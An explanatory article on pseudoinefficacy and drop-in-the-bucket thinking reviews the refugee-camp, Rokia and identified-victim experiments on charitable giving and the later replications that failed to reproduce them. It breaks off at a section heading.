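# Pseudoinefficacy and the feeling that one's help is a drop in the bucket

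## The feeling that helping is futile, and when it is a mistake

Pseudoinefficacy is a term from the psychology of charitable giving for an "illusion of ineffectiveness" (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, *Pseudoinefficacy*, 2015). Help that would do real good feels less worthwhile because there are other people the helper cannot reach. The illusion matters because people who believe they can achieve nothing tend not to try, and some of them could have achieved a good deal.

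An experiment in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) uses a scenario in which an official of a small country can pay for enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees abroad from dying of cholera. In one version the water goes to a camp of 11,000 people, and in the other to a camp of 250,000. The two programmes cost about the same and save the same number of people, but 4,500 is about 41% of the small camp and 1.8% of the large one. Describing the help as a share of the camp therefore makes it sound much smaller in the large camp, even though it saves just as many lives.

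Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so the value of saving a given number of people should not depend on how many others remain unsaved. This is a moral premise, and it allows exceptions. The size of a camp could matter for reasons unrelated to the proportion of people saved. A small supply of water might start a riot in a large and desperate crowd, or cholera might spread more easily there, so that some of those saved would fall ill again. If either happened, the water would save fewer than 4,500 people in the large camp, and an official trying to save the most lives would be right to prefer the small one.

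### No effect, a small effect, and a felt lack of effect

Actual inefficacy means that an act would change nothing that matters. A water-purification plane that breaks down on arrival saves nobody. Sandbags piled to half the height of a flood may leave the town as flooded as it would have been without them. A bank that refuses to lend to a coal mine has little effect on the mine if another bank lends the same sum a week later. Economists and campaigners call it substitution when others do what one actor refrains from doing.

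Most help does some good without solving the whole problem. Water for the large camp saves thousands of people but doesn't end the epidemic. Drop-in-the-bucket thinking means judging help worthless because it addresses only a tiny share of the whole problem. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, trace the idea to the philosopher Peter Unger, who called it "futility thinking" and observed that people feel less obliged to save lives when those lives are a few among overwhelmingly many at risk. Part of the trouble is that the same aid to a country in famine can accurately be described as saving 1,000 people or as making only a tiny dent in world hunger.

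Proportion dominance is the habit of giving more weight to the share of people saved than to the number saved, as when someone would rather save 14 people out of 17 than 15 out of 175. It is milder than drop-in-the-bucket thinking, in which the person decides that saving the 15 is not worth the trouble. Researchers do not always distinguish the two, and *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* treats drop-in-the-bucket thinking as one of several names for the same pattern.

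Pseudoinefficacy can occur even when only two people need help, one within reach and one out of reach, if thinking about the second makes helping the first seem less worthwhile. Drop-in-the-bucket thinking can cause this loss of motivation, but so can sadness about the person out of reach. The help still works in both cases, which is why Västfjäll and colleagues say that "this is not really inefficacy".

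We can tell these cases apart by asking what would change if the person acted, and whether learning about the rest of the problem would alter that.

If helping would change nothing, it really is futile, and the person does well to spend the effort elsewhere. If the rest of the problem affects how much good the help does, as with a riot in the camp or a flood higher than the sandbags, the person is right to consider that when deciding. The mistake is to see helping as less worthwhile after hearing about the rest of the problem, even though the help would do the same good regardless.

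Västfjäll and colleagues offer a version of the test for a single rescuer, based on the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in. Now suppose that a second child begins to drown further away and cannot be rescued. The second death is terrible, but it does not change the first child's chances of being saved, and it is hard to see why it should make the passer-by less willing to help.

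The test has limits. It assumes that the person has some idea of what the act would change, which is often what is in dispute. It also doesn't settle whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. If the water could save 9,000 people in another country instead of 4,500 in the camp, that is a good reason to send it there, but the camp's total population is still irrelevant. And philosophers disagree about contributions spread so thinly that no recipient could notice them.

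### Warm glow, affect and beliefs about efficacy

What donors get out of giving helps explain how help can feel useless even when it works. In the simplest economic model of charity, donors care only about the total that reaches the cause. Such a donor has no reason to prefer giving ten dollars over the government giving the same amount. If a new tax took ten dollars from the donor and passed it to the charity, the donor would give exactly ten dollars less.

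Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that real donors have other motives as well, among them guilt, sympathy, social pressure and the desire for a "warm glow". Warm glow is the good feeling a person gets, or expects to get, from helping. A woman who buys a hungry man a meal enjoys having bought it, and would get less pleasure if a stranger had bought it instead. Andreoni assumed in his model that people care whether a gift is their own or someone else's, which implies that public money only partly displaces private giving.

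Warm glow is the helper's feeling, which matters for pseudoinefficacy because that feeling can fade without the help doing any less good. If a woman pays for a man's meal, he benefits just as much even if her glow fades.

Warm glow is a form of affect, a feeling that something is good or bad. Affect can influence judgements it has no bearing on. A flat may seem cramped to a buyer who views it after a bad night's sleep. But according to *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, information without affect lacks meaning, and people do not use it in their judgements. A donor who felt nothing about cholera would probably not send water to either camp. People cannot reliably tell where a bad feeling comes from, so sadness about one child can make them reluctant to help another.

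Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished self-efficacy, "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior", from outcome expectancy, a person's estimate that the behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. Later researchers mostly call outcome expectancy response efficacy, the belief that an action would work if carried out, as *What motivates people to defend science* explains. Bandura subsequently extended the theory to collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal.

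Blood donation gives an example of each. A man has self-efficacy if he believes he can get to the clinic and sit through the needle. He has response efficacy if he believes his blood will help a patient. He has collective efficacy if he believes the town's donors can together keep the hospital supplied. He may hold any one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a man who faints at needles may still be sure that donated blood saves lives.

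Bandura added that people don't do many things they could do "with certainty of success" because they have no incentive. For some donors, a good part of the incentive is warm glow, the pleasure of giving. Such a donor could firmly believe that the money will arrive and save a child, and still keep it because the thought of the other children has spoiled that pleasure.

The word pseudoinefficacy therefore covers two things, and a person may have one without the other. One is a mistaken belief that help would do little or nothing. The other is a loss of the good feeling that helping would bring, even though the person still believes the help would work. Better information about what the help achieves might correct the mistaken belief, but it is much less clear that it would bring back any of the good feeling.

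### Judging an option alone or beside another

People's choices depend heavily on whether they judge one option at a time or compare two, and the results of several experiments on helping depend on this difference. In separate evaluation, a person judges an option alone, while in joint evaluation the person sees it alongside its alternatives.

The standard illustration is an experiment on the price of dinnerware by Christopher Hsee and others, which Västfjäll and colleagues recount. One set held 24 intact pieces. A larger set held the same 24, some more intact pieces, and some broken ones, so a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have more usable dinnerware. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller set offered more, but people who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

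Västfjäll and colleagues favour the explanation that people who judge a set on its own average its parts when they should add them. Suppose a buyer's liking for the intact pieces in a set is worth +4 and the broken ones add 0. The sum is 4, but the average is 2. If feelings about people combine in the same way, a donor who feels warmly about a child they can help and miserable about one they can't may end up feeling lukewarm, and may mistake that feeling for an opinion about the first child.

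Averaging is one reason separate evaluation can mislead. Another is that some numbers are hard to judge on their own. An official who reads only about the large camp has no obvious way to tell whether 4,500 is a lot of people to save. The figure 1.8% is much easier to judge, because everyone knows that percentages stop at 100. An official who reads about both camps together can easily see that the number saved is 4,500 in each.

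For this reason psychologists often treat a change of mind under joint evaluation as a sign that the earlier judgement was an error, which people correct when they can. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because seeing two scenarios that differ in a single detail can also suggest to participants that the detail must matter, or the researcher would not have varied it. Participants in a separate design see only one scenario, so they don't get this hint.

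### A slow form and a fast form

*Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), a manuscript that preceded the 2015 paper, describes two forms of pseudoinefficacy. In one, an official works out that 4,500 is 1.8% of 250,000 and gives up. In the other, a donor looks at photographs of two children, learns that one is beyond help and loses enthusiasm without doing any arithmetic.

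The slow form comes from reasoning about proportions in large groups of people, or from picturing one's help as a drop in a bucket, and it probably leads to despair or hopelessness. The fast form occurs when there are only a few identified people, with names and faces, and some of them can't be helped. An almost immediate bad feeling, perhaps sadness, then dampens the warm glow of helping the rest. The published paper names only the fast form, which is the one its experiments study, but the idea of a slow form is still useful for describing what happens when people think about camps, famines and other large problems.

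The labels are based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Here slow thinking can cause the error, whereas in popular accounts it usually corrects the errors of fast thinking. The official does the division correctly but misuses the answer.

The two forms also seem to require different evidence. If the slow form is at work, motivation should fall as the share falls, and a donor who could help half of those in need should be fairly keen to give. If the fast form is at work, that donor should still lose some warm glow, because half of the people remain out of reach. In practice the forms will often overlap. A charity's letter may put one child's photograph under a statistic about millions, and a reader who doesn't donate may be reacting to the proportion, to the misery the letter describes, or to both.

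### Why the question matters for global threats

With a global threat, almost every contribution is a small share. Split equally among about eight billion people, each person's part is one in eight billion, and even a national government may be able to contribute only a percent or two. If having a small share were enough reason to do nothing, nearly everyone would have that reason, including people whose combined efforts would have been enough.

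Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman (2019), in *Efficacy, Action, and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks*, describe the beliefs that action is possible and effective as essential to motivating and sustaining action on climate change. People who worry about the climate may still do nothing because they think their actions do not matter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* connects this to the difficulty of seeing the effect of any one action in such a complex system. The official with the water had the figure of 4,500, but someone who gives up a car has no such figure for the good it did, and can much more easily work out that one car is a negligible part of the world's traffic.

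The discouragement can turn into fatalism, the belief that an outcome is inevitable whatever an individual does. *Barriers to public engagement with biodiversity conservation* describes fatalistic audiences who care about an issue but remain passive. It gives the example of people who hear about an overwhelming rate of extinction and cannot imagine making a meaningful difference.

But some of these doubts may be justified. Actual inefficacy is a more serious possibility for a global problem than for a child drowning in a pond. If a passenger decides not to fly, the plane may take off anyway with an empty seat, and if a country shuts a refinery, a neighbour may expand one. How often this happens depends on how airlines plan their schedules and how oil markets respond, and nobody can work it out from the size of the passenger's or the country's share of the problem.

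## Clean water for refugee camps: the same lives saved in a larger crowd

In the summer of 1994 more than a million people fled the war in Rwanda for neighbouring Zaire, and many caught diseases from dirty water. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used the crisis to test whether people place less value on saving a given number of lives when more lives are in danger.

In their first experiment, 54 undergraduates took the role of an official who could send water to the small camp or the large one. They compared each water programme with two domestic programmes, one for roads and one for jobs. They saw two programmes at a time and marked their preference on a scale from −6 to +6, but never saw the two camps on the same page. In these comparisons, water for the small camp scored 0.45 on average and water for the large camp scored −0.20. The gap is small for a 13-point scale, but chance alone would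 rarely produce it.

The researchers then asked directly whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp. About 44% of the students chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger and 42% had no preference, although nearly all of them had just agreed that the water would save the same number of lives in each. Only one student mentioned the danger of a riot. Seven mentioned the spread of disease, and several of them saw this as a reason to help the larger camp.

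The second experiment produced a much bigger difference. 162 University of Oregon students each read eight scenarios about sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 patients alive each day. In a small camp, the plane would meet a further 45% of the need for clean water, and in a large camp a further 2%. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59%.

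In half of the scenarios, the plane's equipment had a 60% chance of working, which cut the expected number of survivors by 40%. This lowered the average benefit rating by about a third of a point. A larger camp lowered it by almost two points, even though the number of people saved was the same.

Some students misunderstood the scenarios. The researchers excluded the 17% who believed that the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps. They kept the 23% who believed that it would save more in the large camps, a mistake that should have made the effect smaller.

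### Funding a cure, and comparing cures side by side

In a third experiment, another 165 Oregon students imagined running a charitable foundation and said how many lives a new treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. They answered for three diseases that had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year. About 65% of them required more lives saved for diseases that killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000, so a typical member of this group would have paid for a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the disease with the fewest deaths but refused one that saved 90,000 from the disease with the most. Another 28% gave the same figure for all three diseases, with a median of 100 lives.

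The same students then ranked three treatments shown side by side. One saved 10,000 people, 67% of those who would otherwise die. The others saved 15,000 (9%) and 20,000 (7%). This time 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved and 16% ranked them by the share, with the rest somewhere in between. Comparing the treatments directly probably helped, but Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues point out that the ranking task also drew attention to the lives each treatment would save, whereas the earlier task had drawn attention to the size of each disease.

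### Pedestrians, airports and anthrax

Proportion dominance also appears outside refugee camps and with smaller numbers. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) asked people to rate a safety programme that would save two pedestrians a year. One group read that the two were among four people who died each year at a particular intersection, and another read that they were among 1,700 who died each year in road accidents in Pennsylvania. According to Bartels and Burnett, the first group rated the programme more highly.

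Jenni and Loewenstein considered four explanations for why the public will spend far more to save a known victim, such as a child trapped in a well, than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths. Known victims are more vivid, their deaths are more certain without a rescue, the decision comes after the accident has happened, and a rescue can save a high proportion of those at risk, since the child in the well is the only one in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein's two studies strongly supported only the last explanation, according to *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003).

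People can support a measure more strongly when its benefit is given as a percentage, even if it saves fewer lives. In a study reported in 2002, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they would support buying new safety equipment for an airport, on a scale from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 among those who read that the equipment would save 150 lives, and 13.6 among those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is 147.

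Nobody in the airport study saw both descriptions, so participants could not compare them. In 2006, Daniel Bartels let people compare both options by asking them to choose between two cities under an anthrax attack. They could save 225 of the 300 people expected to die in one city or 230 of the 920 expected to die in the other. Bartels and Burnett report that nearly half preferred to save the 225. When Bartels later asked how much the number saved and the proportion saved should each matter, participants still did not give the number the highest possible importance.

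### Why the share carries so much weight

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called the pattern psychophysical numbing and compared it with how people perceive light. In some studies, perceived brightness grows with the square root of the light's intensity, so a lamp four times as strong looks only twice as bright. If the felt size of a death toll grows in the same way, cutting a toll from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces the felt loss by √2,000 − √1,000, or about 13 units, while cutting a toll from 99,000 to 98,000 reduces it by about 1.6. Saving a thousand people would then seem worth about eight times as much in the smaller disaster. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) still uses a similar curve to explain why people value a life less when it is one of many in danger.

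The plane experiment does not fit the curve very well. If 1,500 patients were 2% of those who needed water in a large camp, 75,000 needed it in total. In some scenarios earlier aid already covered 93% of them, which left about 5,000 without water. A small camp at the start of its crisis had about 3,000 without water, so on the numbing account the plane should have looked nearly as valuable in the large camp as in the small one. But the students rated the plane lower for large camps, and by just as much when almost everyone there had water as when almost nobody did. In both cases they had read that the plane would meet another 2% of the need.

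This suggests that the students were responding to the percentage. Slovic and colleagues explained the airport result similarly, arguing that 98% is much easier to judge on its own than 150 lives. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who studied the same pattern in 1997, thought that people confuse relative quantities with absolute ones. Confusion might explain the airport study, but Bartels and Burnett object that it cannot easily explain the anthrax choice, where people can see both numbers.

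Bartels and Burnett think that whether people prefer to save a larger number or a larger share depends on whether they picture those at risk as individuals or as a single group. Saving most of a group, unlike saving a small part of it, feels like nearly completing something. They tested this with short animations in which small figures representing those at risk either wandered onto the screen along separate paths or moved together in formation. The figures always ended up in the same rows, and participants then chose between saving a larger number and saving a larger share. On a scale from 0 (strongly favouring the number) to 1 (strongly favouring the share), people who had seen the figures move together averaged 0.56, and people who had seen them arrive separately averaged 0.34.

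Another experiment, in which participants judged which choice was morally obligatory, had a similar result. The animation had the largest effect on people who said the issue touched their core moral convictions. The idea is appealing because the numbers were identical in both versions and only the mental picture changed. But the two experiments had only 30 and 50 participants, and both results were barely statistically significant.

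Arvid Erlandsson, Fredrik Björklund and Martin Bäckström concluded in 2014 that the perceived usefulness of the help, not sympathy for the victims, explains the effect. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, attributes it to perceived impact, because a project that reaches a small share of those in need seems like a drop in a bucket. *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations* likewise attributes the effect to how much good people think the help does. Evidence of this sort is partly correlational, so people may call a project useful because they already like it.

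Västfjäll and colleagues allow that the camp results could come from a weakened warm glow or from a sense that the help was too small. The experiments cannot show which, because the students rated benefits and made decisions but did not report their feelings. If Erlandsson and his colleagues are right, the better explanation is that the students misjudged how much the water would achieve.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

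The most thorough attempt to repeat the camp experiments, *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), had mixed results. The researchers collected data in five rounds from a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that camp size accounts for once other influences are set aside.

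The plane experiment replicated both times. The effect was 0.55 in the original and 0.62 and 0.24 in the replications, all large by the standards of psychology. The experiment with roads and jobs failed to replicate all three times, and each time people instead preferred to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp. The original effect was 0.14 in favour of the small camp, while the replications found 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in favour of the large one. The replications deserve more weight because their samples were much bigger than the original 54 students.

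Erlandsson tested proportion dominance along with six other influences on helping, such as the victims' age and nationality. In his two experiments on proportions, about 1,650 people read about medical projects that cost $100,000. Some rated how attractive a single project was from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and some had to pick one of two.

| Patients treated, out of those in need | Ratings when seen alone | Ratings side by side | Picked the project with the higher share |
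|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 against 6 of 100 | 79 and 44 | 80 and 57 | 84% |
| 6 of 6 against 6 of 100 (second experiment) | 78 and 50 | 83 and 54 | 77% |
| 4 of 4 against 6 of 100 | 73 and 44 | 80 and 63 | 46% |
| 4 of 5 against 6 of 100 | 74 and 50 | 70 and 58 | 38% |

When both projects treated six patients, participants clearly preferred the one that treated a higher share, however Erlandsson asked the question. Comparing options side by side led buyers to correct their judgement of the broken dinnerware, but it did not make these participants indifferent between two projects that did equal good.

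Seeing the two projects side by side made more difference when the one that treated a higher share of patients treated two fewer people. Among people who saw only one project, the one that treated four patients got far higher ratings than the one that treated six. People who saw both still rated the project that treated four higher, but they divided a budget almost evenly between the two. When they had to choose one, slightly more of them picked the project that treated six, though the majority was too small to rule out an even split.

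Proportion stood out among the seven influences when people judged one project alone. In that setting, the ratings did not depend on whether the patients were children or adults, or fellow citizens or foreigners. However, all of Erlandsson's projects were hypothetical, and the sacrifice was never more than two patients.

Some of these results may have held while others reversed because the successful experiments stated the percentage explicitly. The plane scenarios gave the share of the camp's need that the water would meet, and Erlandsson's tables stated that a project would treat 100% or 6% of those in need. In the roads-and-jobs experiment, the main difference between the camps was their populations, and readers may take a larger population as a sign of greater need. Ziano and colleagues list several other possible explanations, including how people compared the programmes, their ideology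 and whether they put their own country first. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is correct.

### When a share is a good reason

Outside an experiment, donors seldom know exactly how many people a programme will save, so the share it reaches can be a useful clue. A clinic that cures two thirds of its patients probably has a better treatment than one that cures 7%. Some of the students who required treatments for more common diseases to save more lives may have been reasoning this way, since a good treatment for a disease that kills 290,000 people should save many of them. But the share is no longer useful once donors know how many lives each programme will save and the cost is the same.

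Solving a problem completely can bring extra benefits. After the last cases of smallpox, countries could stop vaccinating against it, so preventing those cases was worth more than preventing the same number in the middle of an epidemic. Erlandsson's participants may have felt something similar about treating six patients out of six, although his scenarios did not mention any extra benefit. The students in the plane experiment rated the water a little higher when it would bring a camp to 95% of its need than when the camp had received little aid before (5.73 versus 5.27), but they were no more willing to send the plane.

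Each refugee's chance of rescue is higher in the small camp, but the official is deciding for everyone in the camp, and the total is the same. A 41% chance for each of 11,000 people and a 1.8% chance for each of 250,000 both come to about 4,500 lives. Someone who cares about each person's chances may still naturally think that the bigger chance is worth more. Jenni and Loewenstein cite evidence that people will pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10% risk of death as to avoid a 1% risk.

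The strongest argument for considering more than the number of lives saved is that the distribution of deaths can matter. Jenni and Loewenstein accept that a thoughtful person might be more upset by a disease that kills a whole family, or many people in one small area, than by one that kills as many people scattered around the country. Survivors lose more when they lose their community as well as its members. But the groups in these experiments often depend only on how the researcher describes them. The two pedestrians saved at the intersection can also be counted against Pennsylvania's 1,700 road deaths, and changing the denominator doesn't affect them. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of a disease that kills everyone in the tenth of the population susceptible to it. It probably makes no sense to treat it differently from a disease that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone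 is susceptible.

A reason of this kind is hard to find for the people who chose to save 225 of 300 from anthrax. Five more people die under their choice than under the alternative, and losing 300 people would not destroy a city.

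## Rokia and the starving millions: adding statistics to one child's story

The people in the camp and anthrax experiments made hypothetical choices that cost them nothing. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) gave people real money and then invited them to donate some of it.

An experimenter approached people sitting alone at a university in Pennsylvania and offered them $5 to fill in a survey about the technology they used. Each person then received five one-dollar bills, a receipt, a blank envelope and a letter inviting them to give any part of the $5 to the charity Save the Children. They wrote the amount they wanted to give on a form and sealed it in the envelope with the money. The experimenter did not know which version of the letter each person had, and left them to decide in private. Save the Children received the donations.

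In one experiment, 159 people each got one of three letters. The first had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was "desperately poor" and at risk of starving, and promised that any donation would go to her. The second had no picture and listed facts about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. The third contained both the material about Rokia and the list of facts.

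People who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and people who read only the statistics gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift by 40%.

None of the statistics was about Mali, and they did not change what a dollar could do for Rokia. A reasonable preference for helping elsewhere, such as in the Ethiopian famine, probably does not explain the drop in donations, because people whose letter was only about the wider crisis gave the least.

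### Less sympathy or a sense of futility

Small and colleagues wanted to know whether careful thought makes people less generous. They thought that a child's story produces sympathy at once, while statistics produce very little. Deliberation can weaken sympathy's influence on a decision but can't easily create sympathy. It should therefore reduce gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to anyone else.

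They tried two other ways of making people deliberate. In an experiment with 121 people, half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. In another, with 165 people, some first did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The rest answered questions about their feelings, such as how the word "baby" made them feel.

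| Prompt to deliberate | Gift to Rokia without it | Gift to Rokia with it | Gift after statistics alone, without it | Gift after statistics alone, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson about the research | $2.83 | $1.36 | $1.17 | $1.26 |
| Statistics added to Rokia's letter | $2.38 | $1.43 | $1.14 | not applicable |
| Sums instead of questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.19 | $1.45 | $1.54 |

Each prompt reduced the average gift to Rokia by between 40% and 52%, and neither the lesson nor the arithmetic significantly changed gifts for the statistical victims.

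Västfjäll and colleagues, including Slovic, later gave a different explanation for why donations fell when the letter combined Rokia's story with statistics. They suggest that learning about the starving millions caused bad feelings, which cancelled some of the warm glow of helping Rokia. They also mention a related possibility, that giving a dollar or two to one girl seemed like a drop in the bucket beside so much hunger. Either effect would count as pseudoinefficacy.

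Small and colleagues expected the combined letter to raise less partly because the statistics would remind donors of all the people who would get no help. They also accepted that people shown statistics might have given little because no gift of theirs could make an appreciable difference to the problem. They designed the experiment with sums to avoid this complication, since working out the speed of an object would not remind people of famine in Ethiopia. The people who did the sums still gave Rokia about half as much as those who answered questions about feelings, so deliberation can apparently reduce giving without making people feel that their help is futile. But the statistics in the combined letter could have both made people deliberate and discouraged them, and we can't separate these effects from the donations alone.

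The evidence on sympathy also doesn't fit the theory neatly. In the experiment with the lesson, people rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the lesson did not significantly change their ratings. It may have changed how much those feelings influenced donations. Among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, the correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups. Perhaps people who had read the lesson felt just as sorry for Rokia but trusted the feeling less. To test the later explanation, the researchers would also have needed to ask how good people expected to feel about giving and how much they thought their gift would achieve.

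### The identified victim effect

Rokia is the best-known example of the identified victim effect, the claimed tendency to give more to a named individual than to unnamed or statistical victims. Researchers have used the term for several comparisons, not all of which involve names or large numbers.

The simplest version is an earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein, in which people could share money with an anonymous player who had lost theirs. They gave more if they drew the other player's number before deciding than if they drew it afterwards, although they learned nothing about the person from it. Similarly, people gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, when they read in its appeal that a family "has been selected" than when they read that one "will be selected".

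Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, tested whether identifying people also increases donations when there are several of them. Participants read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed an expensive treatment, with the same total sum needed in both cases. People gave considerably more to a single child when they saw identifying details such as a picture, but the details made little difference to what they gave the group. According to *Compassion Fade*, people see an individual as a more coherent unit than a group, so they think about an individual more and form stronger impressions.

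In a related study, Kogut and Ritov let some people give to a single child, to a group, or to both, while others saw only one of the two appeals. Those who saw both gave similar amounts to the child and the group, but fewer of them donated and their average gift was smaller. As with Rokia's combined letter, people gave less when they had more information about people in need.

The important comparison for pseudoinefficacy is between one child's story alone and the same story with a reminder of other people in need. The reminder could reduce donations even if stories about named children raised no more money than statistics did.

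### What later tests found

Later research has found little sign of the identified victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one attempt by Maier, Wong and Feldman to replicate the work of Small and colleagues, and classes it as a failure. In the replication, the effect had a partial eta squared of 0.000, compared with 0.06 for the difference between Rokia and the statistics in the original experiment with the lesson. The replication was conceptual, meaning that it tested the same idea without copying every detail of the procedure.

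Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalysed a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results, which had found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. That correlation accounts for only a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's responses. The reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimated correlation to 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

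Another team recruited 2,003 Americans online for a close replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, which had used 120 people, and analysed answers from 1,835. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give some of it towards a $500,000 drug for one child or for eight. The amount they would give was not affected by the number of children, the identifying details, or the combination of the two. The sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original. However, the researchers distorted the children's photographs to make them harder to recognise, which may have weakened the appeal.

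Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter differed from the statistics in several ways. Her letter had a picture, told a child's story and explained how the money would help, while the statistics were a list with no picture or explanation, and many of the people they described were adults. Any of these differences could have produced the gap between $2.38 and $1.14. They are much less of a problem when comparing Rokia's letter with the combined letter, which kept her picture, her story and the promise that the money would go to her.

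In their first experiment, Hart and colleagues showed 924 people an appeal for women living in poverty in Kenya or the United States. The appeal described a single mother called Ruth, five named women, millions of women, or Ruth together with the millions. Participants said how much they would donate if they won $50 in a draw. The second experiment, with 1,085 people, paired a story or statistics with a photograph, a map or no image, so that the image varied independently of the text. Neither experiment found a significant difference between appeals about an individual and appeals about many people. The appeal that combined Ruth with the millions, the closest to Rokia's combined letter, did not reproduce the drop in giving.

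*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports that identifying a child can change people's feelings without increasing their gifts. In one experiment, 984 people imagined that a kindergarten had asked them to help buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who saw a picture of one of the children offered $64 on average and those who saw no picture offered $73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers added a short story about a four-year-old called Laura, the more personal appeals produced stronger feelings but no larger donations. In a later experiment about children with cancer, a personal letter from parents also affected people's feelings, but drew smaller hypothetical donations than a description of the hospital's work.

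### Cash, imaginary money and the case for an effect

Small and colleagues gave people real dollar bills, while most later researchers asked people online what they would do with hypothetical money. This could explain some of the difference in results, because hypothetical gifts cost nothing and people may be less moved by a child on a screen while they hurry through a paid survey. But it cannot explain why Kogut and Ritov's experiment failed to replicate, because the gifts in the original were hypothetical too.

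Tests with real donations do not clearly favour the effect either. In *Compassion for all*, a study of online crowdfunding, projects raised more money when the group of victims appeared larger. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review of replications led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam found that the identified victim effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known.

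In an interview, Social Science Bites' *Deborah Small on Charitable Giving* (2023), Small was still "confident of that key effect" but less confident about the many published conditions that supposedly strengthen or weaken it. Small also said that field experiments and observations of real giving provide fairly good evidence for the effect, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Bekkers and his colleagues.

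The best statistical support comes from *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants. People were somewhat less willing to help larger groups of victims (r = −0.11). They also expected to feel less good about helping larger groups (−0.12) and to have less impact (−0.21), but group size had no significant effect on their empathic concern. This pattern fits Västfjäll and colleagues' explanation better than the idea that people lose sympathy.

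These figures call for caution. The review by Bekkers and his colleagues warns that meta-analyses of published studies probably overstate effects, because replications consistently find weaker results. People who already want to give may also persuade themselves that their money will achieve a lot. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined 124 papers on charitable giving and found a correlation of 0.42 between donations and how effective people thought their giving was. In experiments that varied effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.03.

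*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2026) still lists featuring individuals among the best-supported ways for charities to raise more money. Its main evidence for this is the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, and its search for reviews ended in March 2021, before most of the failed replications appeared.

The claim about deliberation has some independent support. Moche and colleagues describe their own earlier experiment, in which prompting people to deliberate reduced gifts to a single identified victim without increasing gifts to many victims, as Small and colleagues had found. Deliberation may therefore sometimes reduce giving even if people do not generally give more to a named child.

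### What this means for pseudoinefficacy

Västfjäll and colleagues began with two results: people gave less to Rokia when statistics accompanied her story, and they preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a smaller camp to saving the same number in a larger one. When other researchers repeated the camp study, they found the opposite preference. The Rokia result now looks weak too, because it came from groups of about 50 people and the most similar later test did not find it. This evidence gives charities little reason to expect that mentioning the wider problem will reduce donations.

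The failures do not refute pseudoinefficacy, because Västfjäll and colleagues later tested a different claim. Readers of Rokia's letter were not told that the other hungry people were beyond help, and they could assume that Save the Children was helping many of them with other people's money. In the later experiments, most of which measured warm glow instead of donations, participants usually read that particular children could not be helped. Reading this could reduce warm glow even if naming a victim never increased donations. But Moche and colleagues found that feelings can change while donations stay the same, so a loss of warm glow would not by itself show that people give less.

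## One child helped, six out of reach: the experiments that named pseudoinefficacy

Västfjäll and colleagues ran seven experiments in Sweden and the United States to find out how donors react when they learn that particular children will not be helped. They never showed more than seven children at once, so that the help would not look like a drop in the bucket. In six of the experiments, they collected no donations and instead asked people how much warm glow they would expect to feel if they gave.

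### One of two children, one of seven

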